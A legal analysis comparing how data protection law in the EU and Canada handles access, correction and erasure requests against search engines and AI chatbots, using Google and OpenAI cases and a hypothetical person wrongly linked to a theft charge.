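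The search engine cases support the lenient reading to some extent. Delisting leaves the *Gazette* article in Google's index, and a filter that reliably kept the charge out of answers about Marta Keel would similarly leave the charge in the model. I think the comparison is fair if the only problem is that the chatbot brings up an old charge when somebody asks about her. It fails if the developer had no right to train on the article, because the developer would still benefit from unlawful processing even with the filter.

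Only future answers about the invented conviction can still be corrected, so a filter, an edit to the model or a correct page should be able to satisfy the law if the company can show that it works. If the chatbot reads a page reporting the acquittal before it answers, that page comes close to the supplementary statement that Article 16 allows.

Graßhoff and colleagues conclude that the two rights cannot currently be enforced effectively. That seems too pessimistic for a chatbot that one company runs on its own computers, since the company can combine a filter with a search and test the result. Their conclusion is about right for published weights. A developer that has passed a model to known recipients must tell them about an erasure or a correction, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and the CNIL would also have the developer send them the new version. A developer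 that has made the model public must take reasonable steps to inform others of an erasure request, but the GDPR has no equivalent rule for corrections. Meta has counted more than a billion downloads of its Llama models, so it could hardly inform everyone who has a copy.

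## Access to the data behind a result or an answer

Marta Keel could write a much better request for correction or removal if she knew what a company held about her and where it came from. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her ask for both, free of charge and without giving a reason. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that she doesn't have to find out first whether a model contains anything about her.

The company must first confirm whether it processes her data. If it does, it must give her a copy and tell her why it has the data, what kinds of data it has, who has received or will receive them, and how long it expects to keep them. If the data did not come from her, it must also pass on "any available information as to their source". If it makes automated decisions about her that have serious effects, it must explain the logic behind them. The copy must not harm the rights of other people.

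### Why search engines had little trouble with access

The Court of Justice's main search engine cases were about removing links and hardly dealt with access, probably because a search engine more or less answers an access request whenever somebody searches their own name. Marta Keel sees the same six pages that a landlord would see, and each link shows its publisher. If she wants to know how the *Gazette* heard about the charge, she has to ask the *Gazette*.

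The results page doesn't show her everything. Results vary by country, and the index may contain pages about her that a search for her name doesn't bring up, though a page that nobody finds does her little harm. She also can't see who has searched for her. Those people receive her data, but a list of them would reveal information about them, such as that a particular landlord had looked her up.

### What OpenAI sent Łukasz Olejnik

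Łukasz Olejnik, an independent security and privacy researcher, asked ChatGPT for his biography. The answer credited him with articles he had not written and gave one article the wrong title and date. On 27 March 2023 he asked OpenAI to correct the text and to send him all the information it had about him, including any outside data it had used. His lawyer's complaint to the Polish data protection authority describes what followed (Gawronski (2023), in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*). The complaint gives only one side's account, but it quotes the emails.

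OpenAI replied that it could not change the statement but could stop ChatGPT from generating his name, which he had not asked for. It also attached a document whose headings closely followed Article 15. The data it offered to copy for him were his account details, billing information, IP address, chat history, uploads, support messages and forum activity.

All of this concerned Olejnik as a customer. The document did not cover personal data in the training text, although OpenAI acknowledged that its training data included some. Marta Keel has never had an account, so a similar reply would have given her nothing, even if the *Gazette* article had appeared in the training data several times.

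OpenAI described its sources in one sentence, saying roughly that it used public sources such as the internet and third parties it had vetted. Gawronski argues that OpenAI should at least have named the third parties and the categories of sources. The wording of Article 15 supports this and may require more. Common Crawl, for instance, stores each page with its web address, so a developer that has kept those addresses has more precise information available.

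OpenAI listed general categories of recipients, such as vendors and affiliates. In January 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice had ruled that a company must name the actual recipients unless it cannot identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Gawronski also counts the people who ask ChatGPT about Olejnik as recipients, but accepts that a category is enough for them because OpenAI could not say who they were. OpenAI may be able to identify many of them, however, since many users have accounts in their own names. Protecting these users' privacy is a better reason for not naming them.

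Olejnik had also asked about the logic of any automated processing. OpenAI answered that the rules on automated decisions did not apply because a human always types the prompt. This is reasonable for a biography that Olejnik requested himself, but less convincing for a letting agency's screening tool, because in December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

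Olejnik writes in *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity* that his correspondence with OpenAI lasted about three months and never produced a comprehensible answer about what data the company held on him or how it had obtained them. He filed the complaint on 29 August 2023. Three weeks later, Poland's Personal Data Protection Office confirmed that it was handling the case and would put questions to OpenAI (*The technology has to be compliant with the GDPR*, 2023).

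That November his lawyer asked the authority to find out what procedures OpenAI had for access requests (Gawronski, 2023, *Letter to supplement the position of Mr. Łukasz Olejnik in the complaint*). According to the letter, the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse had just sent OpenAI another 79 questions and doubted whether people could exercise these rights with ChatGPT at all.

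By February 2024 the Polish authority had sent OpenAI its demands, but Olejnik's lawyers did not know of any reaction (Gawroński and Ćwiakowski (2024), in *Challenging Silicon Valley*). On 20 May 2025 the authority's president expected to announce within weeks whether ChatGPT had broken EU data protection law (Newman (2025), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). No published decision on Olejnik's complaint has come to light since.

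### Where a provider would have to look

A provider might hold data about someone who never used its chatbot. That data could be in the training text, the weights, the pages its system retrieves or other users' conversations.

The training text is the simplest to search, provided the developer still has it. Gawronski infers that OpenAI must have copied the data, since ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in 2021. The inference is sound, but it doesn't show that OpenAI still had the copy two years later. Software can search stored text for "Marta Keel". Her name is rare, so most matches will be about her. Someone named Maria Schmidt would have to add her town, her employer or the address of a page to her request. The matching pages will mention other people, such as the head teacher in the *Gazette* article. The developer can black out those names, or send only the passages about Marta Keel with the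 address of each page.

Nobody can search the weights in this way. A tester can measure how strongly a model connects a given fact with her name, as Staufer did, and can put a few known facts about her before the test sentence so that the model doesn't confuse her with a namesake. Because the tester has to supply the fact being tested, the method might confirm that the model links her to theft, but it can't list everything the model has learned about her.

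Developers also run privacy audits, in which they plant random invented details in the training data and later check whether the model outputs them. Graßhoff and colleagues note that these audits measure a model's general tendency to leak, which may not answer one person's request. The audits also require control over the training, so a company that only runs someone else's model cannot do them. Attempts to extract data from a model may also reveal strangers' details, though a test limited to facts Marta Keel has supplied is much less likely to do so.

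For retrieved pages, a chatbot is in nearly the same position as a search engine. If a person asks which pages it uses to describe her, the company can run the search its system would run for her name and send her the addresses of the pages it finds. These pages are mostly public, so the list reveals nothing new about other people. Identifying the pages used for an answer that a landlord read last March is harder, because it depends on whether the company logged them.

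The company can easily search other users' conversations by computer, but they are by far the most sensitive data to hand over. The landlord may have asked about Marta Keel, a neighbour may have complained about her, and her sister may have wanted advice about a family illness. A search for Marta Keel's name would miss her sister's conversation if the sister wrote only "my sister". If the company sent Marta Keel the conversations it found, it would be giving her other people's private messages.

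She has a stronger claim to the sentences the chatbot generated about her, particularly false ones. A company could send her those without the user's questions and tell her roughly how often they occurred. Even that could identify a user. If the only match dates from the week a landlord turned her down, she will guess that the chat was the landlord's.

### When the company says it cannot identify her

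Article 11 of the GDPR covers organisations that don't need to know who is in their data. Suppose a museum films its entrance to count visitors and never learns their names. If a visitor asks for her data, the museum doesn't have to collect names or run face recognition just to answer her. If it can show that it can't identify her, her rights of access, rectification and erasure don't apply unless she supplies something that identifies her, such as the minute she arrived and the colour of her coat.

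A developer can say much the same about its training text, since it didn't need to know who Marta Keel was to train a model. This is a good reason not to make it compile a register of everybody in the collection, but a poor reason to refuse her request, because she provides her name and perhaps the address of the *Gazette* article, which identify her better than a coat would.

A company has a better argument for refusing access to personal data in a model's weights, because the CNIL accepts that companies generally cannot yet find a particular person in a model. On the wording of the CNIL's guidance, which Graßhoff and colleagues examine, a company that shows it cannot find the person could refuse the request, unless the weights encode the data explicitly.

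The argument does not seem to work for a chatbot that answers questions about people by name. Article 11 is about whether the company can tell whom the data concern. It fairly clearly can when its chatbot answers "Who is Marta Keel?" with her old job and her town, even if it cannot tell which of the model's billions of numbers produced the answer. The article also covers only purposes that do not require the company to identify anyone. Answering questions about named people does require it, since an answer about the wrong Marta Keel would not help the landlord.

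The exception still applies in some cases. A company that uses a copy of a model only to sort invoices has no reason to know whether the weights contain anything about a given person. If a woman named Maria Schmidt gets an answer that mixes the lives of three women, the provider can fairly say that it doesn't know which of them the answer describes.

Graßhoff and colleagues read Article 11 as prohibiting a company from processing extra information only to identify someone. On that reading, auditing a model for one person's request might itself be unlawful. But Article 11 provides only that the company "shall not be obliged" to process such information. Their concern about strangers' privacy is legitimate, but the limit on copies in Article 15 addresses it more directly.

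Regulators have so far written more about other rights than about access. The list of observations on AI in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) includes headings for transparency and the right to object but none for access.

### Whether asking the chatbot counts as access

A provider could tell Marta Keel to type her name into the model, as she would with a search engine. This has some merit, because within seconds she would see, in plain language, the sort of text a landlord sees, which is more than Olejnik learned from OpenAI's document.

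But the answers vary, so she could ask several times and never see the theft charge. Staufer cites research in which small changes of style, or translation into another language, affected what information a model output. An output filter may also block her name while the weights still link it to theft. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that people who can only question a model may wrongly conclude that it holds nothing about them.

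It is just as easy to assume wrongly that a sentence in the answer reflects data the company already held, when the model may have invented it. Asking the chatbot is not a reliable way to find out. When Olejnik asked ChatGPT how it had determined that he was a man, it described an analysis of photographs and biographical sources. That explanation was also generated text, and there is no evidence that the analysis took place.

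In May 2023 the Court of Justice held that a "copy" under Article 15 means a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the person's data. A few chatbot answers are intelligible, but nobody can tell how faithfully they reproduce the data, and they leave out who receives it and how long it is stored. If Marta Keel had to question the chatbot to get her data, she would also be doing the company's work and adding conversations about the theft charge to its records.

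So prompting gives evidence of what the system tells people, but it does not amount to access. A provider could make prompting a useful part of its reply to an access request by running a few hundred prompts itself, in several wordings and languages, with web search on and off. It could then report, for example, that 31 of 300 answers mentioned a theft charge and four mentioned a conviction, and include the matching passages from the training text.

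### Tracing an answer back to the training text

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, and in April 2025 it released a search tool called OLMoTrace. The tool takes an answer from one of the models, finds stretches of it that occur word for word in the training data, and shows the documents that contain them. The search takes seconds, although the data run to trillions of tokens, so companies would find it hard to maintain that nobody can search so much text.

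The search is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training text, sorted by the words that begin there, so the entries for "Marta Keel faces" are next to one another in the list. The software finds them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 42 steps for four trillion entries. The same kind of index can be used to look up a name directly, which is what an access request requires.

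The tool finds only exact matches. If the model writes that Marta Keel "stood accused of taking school money", a search for that phrase will miss an article that uses the words "theft charge". As the institute warns, a match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because a common phrase may occur in thousands of documents. Other methods try to estimate how much each document influenced a model, but Graßhoff and colleagues call measuring the influence of a single piece of training data an open problem.

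Still, if the developer searches under every likely wording and finds no document that mentions Marta Keel together with a conviction, the conviction is probably made up. She can then ask for a correction without looking for a source.

Commercial developers mostly keep their training data secret, but they could run such an index internally and send each person only their own results. That would be safer for Marta Keel than a public index, which the landlord could search by name to find the *Gazette* article after Google had delisted it. The company would therefore need to check who is asking, as Google does, according to Staufer, when it asks for proof of identity with a removal request.

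## How one regulator treated Google Search and ChatGPT

Canada's Privacy Commissioner applied the same statute, PIPEDA, to Google Search in August 2025 and to ChatGPT in May 2026, which allows a direct comparison of search engines and chatbots. PIPEDA gives people no explicit right to erasure or delisting, so the commissioner had to derive any duty to remove information from the statute's general rules. Those rules require organisations to obtain consent, with some exceptions, and to keep personal information as accurate as its purpose requires. Subsection 5(3) also requires that an organisation's purpose in handling personal information be one that a reasonable person would find appropriate "in the circumstances".

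The Google investigation began with one person's complaint about particular links in Google's results, whereas the ChatGPT investigation looked at how OpenAI handled data about everybody. This accounts for some of the differences between the findings.

### The complaint about Google

In June 2017, a person with a problem much like Marta Keel's complained to the commissioner. Years earlier, prosecutors had charged this person with not telling a sexual partner that they had HIV. The prosecutors soon stayed (halted) the case because the public health authority was satisfied that the person posed no current risk. Canada's Criminal Code treats a case that has been stayed for a year as if it had never begun.

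News sites had reported the charge, but only a few of their articles mentioned the stay. Several of the articles appeared at the top of the results for the complainant's name. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation and recommendations concerning Google search engine service’s compliance with its obligations* (2025) quotes the representative's account of what followed. In that account, a landlord invited the complainant back to see a flat, then punched them in the face and shouted about not renting to rapists, and a colleague later tried to have the complainant fired.

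Google first argued that PIPEDA did not apply, because running a search engine was not a commercial activity and because the law exempts information that an organisation uses only for journalism. In October 2018 the commissioner asked the Federal Court to decide both questions. In July 2021 the court held that every part of the service is commercial, because Google trades search results for users' data and profits from the exchange. It also held that the search engine is not journalism, because Google neither controls nor creates the content. The Federal Court of Appeal agreed in September 2023, and Google did not try to appeal further.

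The news sites are exempt for their journalism, so, as in *Google Spain*, a search engine can have duties that the publisher of the same article does not. Neither Canadian court decided whether a duty to delist would violate freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

### Accurate links that still do harm

The complainant argued that the results were inaccurate, because most of the articles left out how the case ended. The commissioner rejected this part of the complaint. An earlier draft policy from the same office had proposed making search engines answer for information on linked pages that somebody had shown to be wrong or out of date. After considering Google's submissions, the commissioner settled on a narrower duty. A search result must faithfully reflect the page it links to, and the page must contain the name that the user searched for. Google had met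 both conditions. (In *TU and RE v Google*, by contrast, the CJEU required Google to remove links to pages that the person's evidence shows to be obviously false.)

The missing outcome still counted against Google under subsection 5(3). The commissioner regards indexing the web and showing results for people's names as generally appropriate. It stops being appropriate when it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm that outweighs the public interest in finding the page through that person's name. For the meaning of significant harm, the commissioner borrowed PIPEDA's definition for data breaches, which includes bodily harm, humiliation, damage to reputation and loss of work. Only if there is such harm does the public interest need weighing, and the commissioner listed seven factors for this:

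- whether the person is a public figure;
- whether the information concerns their working life;
- whether it concerns them as an adult or as a child;
- whether a criminal charge led to a conviction, or ended only because the case took too long;
- whether the information is accurate and up to date;
- whether linking it to the person matters to a current public debate;
- how long ago the page appeared.

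Almost all of these favoured the complainant. The commissioner accepted that Canadians were debating whether prosecutors should bring such charges, but people can follow that debate without searching for this person's name. A Google News search for the name returned nothing, which the commissioner took as a sign that Google's own algorithms had not classed the articles as newsworthy. The few articles that mentioned the stay were of slightly more public interest than the others, but the commissioner thought the harm outweighed that too.

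Five of the factors would favour Marta Keel, but her age at the time and the connection with her work would count against her. Her difficulty would be an earlier step in the Canadian test, where she would have to show that significant harm had happened or was likely. In Europe she can object without proving harm.

The commissioner recommended that Google delist the articles for searches on all or part of the name. The commissioner had also considered having Google rank the articles lower, but a determined stranger would still have found them. Removing them from the index would have hidden them from people searching for other words. Google refused to delist them, saying that the courts should first decide whether PIPEDA contains a right to delisting, when it applies and whether it is compatible with the Charter.

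The commissioner cannot issue binding orders but can ask the Federal Court for one within a year of releasing a report. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) announced on 28 August 2026, more than nine years after the complaint was made, that the commissioner had applied for an order to implement the recommendations.

### What OpenAI collected

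The ChatGPT investigation also began with an individual complaint, in April 2023. A month later the commissioner closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, each applying its own law. The four regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The findings cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already retired. OpenAI refused to let the investigators examine its systems, so they relied on its written answers, interviews with employees and their own tests of the chatbot.

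The regulators accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose and requires a large and varied body of text, some of it about people. But all four found OpenAI's collection overbroad. OpenAI had removed a few categories of website, such as those with pirated or adult content and, for GPT-4, those that compile people's personal details, but it had kept social media, discussion forums and websites for children.

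Later in the investigation, OpenAI described to the regulators a tool that finds and masks identifying details of private people, such as names and phone numbers, in text before training. The regulators inferred that, with enough foresight, OpenAI could have trained its earlier models less intrusively. This inference is not convincing by itself, since a tool that exists now may not have been feasible several years ago. The finding is stronger on the choice of sources, because leaving out children's websites required no new technology.

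OpenAI argued that it had people's implied consent, comparing its crawling to that of search engines. It cited an Alberta court, which had held that people who post on open websites without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The regulators replied that search engines were long established and only helped users find information at its source. ChatGPT was new in 2022, and it wrote new text, some of it false. Nobody posting in a forum ten years earlier could have expected that use, and often the information had been posted by someone other than the person it described.

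That last point matters most for Marta Keel, who never put anything about the charge online. The complainant in the Google case also raised consent, but the commissioner did not decide that issue because subsection 5(3) was enough to settle the case. So the Canadian findings do not show how a search engine that asks nobody for consent meets a requirement that OpenAI failed.

### No test of accuracy about people

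OpenAI breached the accuracy principle that Google had satisfied. The regulators asked OpenAI for any analysis of how accurate ChatGPT was about individuals. OpenAI first cited an outside study in which ChatGPT made things up in 3% of cases, but that study tested summaries of documents given to the model. OpenAI then confirmed that it had never assessed how accurate GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were in general about people. In its internal tests on nine other subjects, including history and mathematics, GPT-4 averaged 70–80% accuracy and GPT-3.5 scored about 19 points lower.

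Under PIPEDA, personal information only has to be as accurate as its purpose requires, but OpenAI let people use ChatGPT for almost any purpose. The regulators contrasted help with a wedding speech, where a mistake matters little, with help assessing a job or housing application. They concluded that users needed enough information to judge whether an answer was accurate enough for their purpose.

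ChatGPT's permanent warning was in small grey letters under the question box, away from the answers. GPT-3.5 never showed its sources, and GPT-4 did so only when it searched the web. In one test, the chatbot wrongly stated that an academic had worked on a certain research project, and repeated the claim when the investigators asked it to confirm.

OpenAI has since published results on how accurately models answer questions about people. On its PersonQA test, without web access, several models answered accurately between 15.5% and 70% of the time, averaging 41%. On a separate test that asks for biographies, GPT-5-Thinking had an error rate of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. Because the tests differ, these figures do not measure how much the models improved. The biographies are also of notable people, and models have far more text to learn from about them than about a school bookkeeper.

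### Access, correction and removal at OpenAI

OpenAI lets account holders download their data, but the regulators found the files hard to read and could not tell whether they were complete. For somebody like Marta Keel, the training data matters more. OpenAI told the regulators that it gives access only to information it can tie directly and uniquely to the person asking, for example through an email address or phone number. Otherwise, it only tells people whether their name appears in the data. The *Gazette* is unlikely to have printed her phone number, so she would probably learn only that her name is in the data.

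OpenAI gave several reasons, including that it has no index of its training data for looking people up and that a search might reveal other people's details. The concern about other people's details is fair, but the lack of an index reflects how OpenAI organises its data, since it could build one like the index behind the Allen Institute's tool. All four regulators found that OpenAI had not done enough about access.

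The federal commissioner nevertheless accepted OpenAI's position for the future, partly because such requests are rare and partly because information that OpenAI cannot link to one person may not be personal information. Neither reason is strong. The same investigation found that people often did not know that OpenAI had collected their data, which would explain why few make such requests. Marta Keel's name and the address of the article would be enough to identify her.

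When someone requests a correction, OpenAI first checks their identity and whether the model produces the disputed statement. It may then try to fix the error with further training. If that fails, it puts the person's verified details, such as their name, on a blocklist, and filters stop ChatGPT from answering questions about those details or displaying them. For deletion requests, OpenAI blocks the details in the same way and also keeps them out of future training. It told the regulators that removing data from a finished model was not currently feasible, although researchers have developed unlearning methods that can suppress facts, though imperfectly.

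The regulators agreed that blocking might sometimes be the only practical alternative to a correction. But when OpenAI could not verify that the information was about the person asking, it neither corrected nor blocked it, and it had no figures on how often this happened. The regulators therefore found that OpenAI had breached the rules on correction and deletion too.

OpenAI then described two newer measures. When someone requests a correction, it can prompt its models to search the web before answering questions about that person. It can also block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest of the answer. It generally treats people as public figures if they have a significant online presence, usually a Wikipedia page. A mayor could therefore have one false claim blocked, but from what OpenAI described, Marta Keel might have her whole name blocked.

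### Why the four regulators disagreed

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it already mostly complied with the law, but it agreed to further steps. Within three months, by 6 August 2026, it would explain its training sources in plainer language and warn people without accounts, before their first question, not to share sensitive information. Within six months, by 6 November 2026, it would make the data it sends users easier to read and report on how it protects old datasets. It would also test a rule that models should refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' young relatives. OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has met every commitment.

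The regulators had originally recommended more, including that OpenAI stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums. They also recommended that it make its models unlearn data collected without consent, or show why that was impossible. The federal commissioner acknowledged that OpenAI's commitments differed from these recommendations in many respects, but accepted that they met the recommendations' aims. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* therefore lists the federal complaint as well-founded and "conditionally resolved". The complaint remains unresolved in British Columbia and Alberta.

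Most of the disagreement is about consent. PIPEDA allows implied consent, depending on how sensitive the information is and what people would reasonably expect. The federal commissioner reasoned that people now know roughly how developers train chatbots, so OpenAI may rely on implied consent for its later models if it also masks most private details.

The laws of British Columbia and Alberta do not allow this reasoning. They recognise unspoken consent if people voluntarily give an organisation their information for an obvious or reasonable purpose, or if the organisation notifies them and they don't decline. Neither happened between Marta Keel and OpenAI. The two provinces' regulators concluded that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for the scraped data and could not do so. Changed expectations cannot make up for missing consent, though the two regulators made no finding about the later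 models.

Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, considered the issues of purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, but consent and retention unresolved. Quebec generally requires a person's consent when a company collects information about them from someone else, and OpenAI had not documented whether its sources had obtained that consent. OpenAI also claimed Quebec's exception for journalistic material. The regulator replied that journalism requires original work and a discipline aimed at accurate and fair reporting, whereas these models generate text statistically. The argument failed for OpenAI as it had for Google, even though OpenAI's system, unlike Google's, creates content.

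Accuracy law also varies by province. Quebec's duty arises only when an organisation uses the information to make a decision about somebody, and its regulator saw no evidence that ChatGPT had done so. British Columbia's duty covers information that an organisation is likely to use in such a decision or disclose to another organisation. A letting agency in Quebec that rejected Marta Keel because of a false answer could therefore breach its accuracy duty, while OpenAI might not.

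### The two findings side by side

The table gives the federal commissioner's position on each duty.

| Duty | Google Search | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on collection | Indexing is generally appropriate | Breach, because the training data was overbroad |
| Consent | Not decided | Breach, but implied consent accepted for later models |
| Accuracy | No breach, because results matched the pages | Breach, because OpenAI never tested accuracy about people and warned users poorly |
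| Access | Not at issue | Breach, later accepted despite its limits |
| Correction | No duty to correct the linked page | Breach, later accepted with web search and blocking |
| Removal | Delist for the person's name | Breach, later accepted with blocking and masking |
| State of the case | Google refused; before the Federal Court | Conditionally resolved |

The accuracy row supports distinguishing text that a company displays from text that its system writes. Google only had to represent the *Gazette* correctly, while OpenAI had to consider whether ChatGPT's own statements about people were true. The rule for Google would also cover AI summaries that misstate their sources, though the finding dealt only with links and snippets.

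The collection row fits the argument that a model developer should do more in advance than a search engine. Google had no duty to look for harmful articles before the complaint, whereas OpenAI should have limited its training data even if nobody complained. Masking is a fairly good way to meet this duty. If the tool works, the model can learn from the *Gazette* that a school bookkeeper faced a theft charge without learning her name, and historians who study such cases lose nothing.

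But masking only affects training, so ChatGPT can still read the *Gazette* article with her name in it when it searches the web. In the investigators' tests, GPT-4 with web search revealed more personal information than GPT-3.5, which could not search, when asked the same questions.

This also exposes a problem with OpenAI's method of correction, which assumes that the web has the right answer. The web reports Marta Keel's charge but not her acquittal, so a search would replace an invented conviction with a true but misleading report. For the person who complained about Google, a search could bring back the articles that the commissioner wants delisted. OpenAI says it trains its models to withhold private or sensitive information even when it is public, which may prevent this. But when OpenAI described that category, it mentioned details such as home addresses, and it had no way to measure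 whether the older models repeated rumours about people.

The commissioner has not said whether a chatbot must leave out pages that a search engine has to delist, but the harm test would justify such a rule.

### Objections to the findings

The main objection to the Google finding is that it restricts lawful journalism. Google argued that delisting would affect the freedom of expression of Google, publishers and readers. One of the media organisations that published the articles agreed, and added that the public has an interest in a complete archive and reliable search results. The commissioner replied that Google's results are not an archive. Google ranks pages to suit its business and already removes or demotes some of them, such as those on sites that publish police mugshots and charge people to take them down.

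This reply answers the point about completeness better than the one about freedom. A company choosing to demote a page is different from a public authority demanding that it do so, and the Charter limits only public authorities. The commissioner's better argument is that delisting removes little.

The Centre for Free Expression's *The “right to be forgotten” arrives in Canada* (2026), a legal commentary written before the court application, treats the publishers' objection as a serious one. It predicts that a court would fairly easily find that delisting limits expression, then focus on whether the limit is justified. The court would ask whether delisting restricts expression no more than necessary and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. The commentary also notes that, unlike the GDPR, PIPEDA contains no explicit right to be forgotten.

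A further difficulty is that subsection 5(3) is about an organisation's purposes, and Google shows these articles for the same purpose as everything else, a purpose the commissioner approves of. The commissioner relied on the words "in the circumstances" and on court decisions that require a case-by-case assessment. If the Federal Court reads the provision more narrowly, the complainant could lose even if delisting would be compatible with the Charter.

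OpenAI objected to the ChatGPT finding, saying it knew of no case in which a Canadian regulator had condemned the use of publicly accessible information for an acceptable purpose. The regulators cited an earlier decision about RateMDs, a website for reviewing doctors, as a counterexample. OpenAI also thought the laws might not suit a technology whose developer has no relationship with the people in its data. The regulators answered that only legislatures can change the consent requirement. Yet the federal commissioner's "pragmatic and flexible" reading of implied consent for later models comes close to changing it. The British Columbia and Alberta regulators avoided this, but their reading raises the problem that Advocate General Jääskinen saw with search engines, because no company that scrapes the open web could obtain consent in the way those provinces' laws require.

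One can also object that the federal commissioner was too lenient. The conclusion that the new safeguards work rests on OpenAI's own evaluations. After some extra training on examples from a public benchmark, the masking tool found 98–99% of the personal details in that benchmark. At that rate, it would miss ten to twenty million details in a collection containing a billion. OpenAI also keeps the unmasked text, which may include articles that their publishers have since corrected or deleted. It has promised to lock away old datasets and use them only to check past research, but the investigators could not inspect its systems to see how it stores them.

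## Who can enforce these duties and what they have ordered

Canada's Privacy Commissioner has to go to court to force Google to comply. Europe's data protection authorities can issue binding orders themselves, and they can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They have used these powers against search engines mostly in cases about one person and a few links. Their best-known order against a chatbot led OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off in Italy for four weeks, but a court has since annulled the fine that followed.

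### Orders about particular links

When someone complains that Google refused a delisting request, the national data protection authority reassesses the case and can order Google to remove specific links from the results for that person's name. Such an order is easy to follow and check because it names the links. The EDPB has noted that authorities received more of these complaints after *Google Spain*, which it took as a sign that people had become more aware of their right to challenge a refusal.

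Broader orders are open to dispute. A court in the Italian region of Umbria ordered Google to remove every result that appeared for a man's name. Google appealed to the Corte di cassazione, Italy's highest court, arguing that the injunction was "generic". The complaint is reasonable, because such an order also hides pages that nobody has assessed. This problem would be harder to avoid with a language model, because an order about the model's weights cannot list web addresses.

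Regulators need to check that companies comply with even narrow orders. In March 2020 Sweden's data protection authority fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, partly because Google had not properly removed two search results that the authority had ordered it to remove after a 2017 inspection. A court later reduced the fine to 52 million kronor.

### How far a delisting reaches

In 2015 France's CNIL ordered Google to apply successful delisting requests to every version of its search engine, not only the European ones. Google offered to hide the delisted results on all its sites from users who seemed to be in the requester's country. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016. Google challenged the fine before the Conseil d'État, which referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union in July 2017.

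In *Google v CNIL*, decided on the same day as *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) ruled that Google had to delist links on its versions for all member states, but not worldwide. Google also had to prevent or seriously discourage people in the EU from reaching the links through other versions. The court accepted that a link can harm somebody in the EU even if the person reading it is elsewhere, and that EU legislators could have required worldwide delisting. But many countries do not recognise a right to delisting, or weigh privacy against information differently, and the court found nothing in the GDPR to show that legislators had meant to settle that balance for the rest of the world.

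The judges added that EU law does not forbid worldwide delisting, so a national authority may still order it after weighing the rights by its own country's standards. The CNIL had not weighed them that way, and the Conseil d'État annulled the CNIL's fine in March 2020. Italy's highest court relied on this permission in November 2022, when it held that Italian authorities could order delisting on non-European versions of a search engine too.

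A chatbot provider can copy Google's compromise with an output filter that works only for users in the EU. If it instead changes the model's weights to unlearn the theft charge against Marta Keel, the charge also disappears for users in Brazil, unless the provider runs a separate European model. The judgment therefore gives some support to a provider that prefers a filter to changing the weights. That support is limited because the Court was dealing with lawful pages that a search engine displayed. An order to stop using data that a developer had no right to train on would rest on different grounds.

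### Orders about how Google handles requests

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined Google LLC €10 million in May 2022. Google had been passing removal requests to Lumen, a Harvard University project that collects demands to take down online content and makes them available to researchers and the public. The information shared could include the person's identity, email address and reasons for the request, as well as the address of the page. The AEPD found that Google had no legal basis for sharing this information and gave people no way to refuse. Sending an erasure request to another public database also defeated the purpose of the request.

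The second half of the case concerned Google's forms, which led people through several pages and made them choose among categories. As a result, Google might handle a privacy request under another law. The AEPD ordered Google to change the process, delete the data it had shared and ask Lumen to delete it too.

The same problem could arise with the blocklists that chatbot companies keep. A developer that sends its customers a list of names and claims to block in their copies of the model would be distributing the information people wanted to hide. The developer would need a legal basis for sharing the list, and it would be safer to send each customer only what the filter needs.

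The Milan court that objected to Google's standardised replies also ordered Google LLC, Google Ireland and Google Italy to change how they handle delisting requests by 15 November 2026, as Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) reported. Google must let people attach documents and must give understandable reasons for a refusal that relate to their own case. It faces a penalty of €20,000 for each day of delay, according to D'Enrico's *Diritto all'oblio, Google deve cambiare procedura* (2026). A year's delay would cost €7.3 million, less than the Spanish fine.

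Google said it disagreed and would appeal. By the end of November there were no public reports of whether it had changed its process in time. *Puoi davvero cancellare il tuo passato da Internet?* (Coraggio, 2026) presents the ruling as important for artificial intelligence too. That seems right, because the order concerns the quality of the reply, not the technology behind the search results. Marta Keel would need to attach the judgment acquitting her whether she wrote to a search company or a chatbot company. The standard document that OpenAI sent Łukasz Olejnik would hardly have met the Milan court's demand for case-specific reasons.

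### Italy's orders to OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it collected, had no apparent legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. It also noted that ChatGPT's statements about people were not always accurate. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

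On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for suspending the ban. Several of them protected people who had never used ChatGPT:

- OpenAI had to explain on its website how it used personal data to train its models.
- It had to give non-users an easily accessible tool to object to that use.
- It had to let people, including non-users, ask for the correction of false data that ChatGPT generated about them, or for erasure if correction was technically impossible.

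OpenAI also had to rely on consent or legitimate interests instead of a contract, which it could not have had with strangers. It reopened the service on 28 April. The Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with producing a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks, and says OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily.

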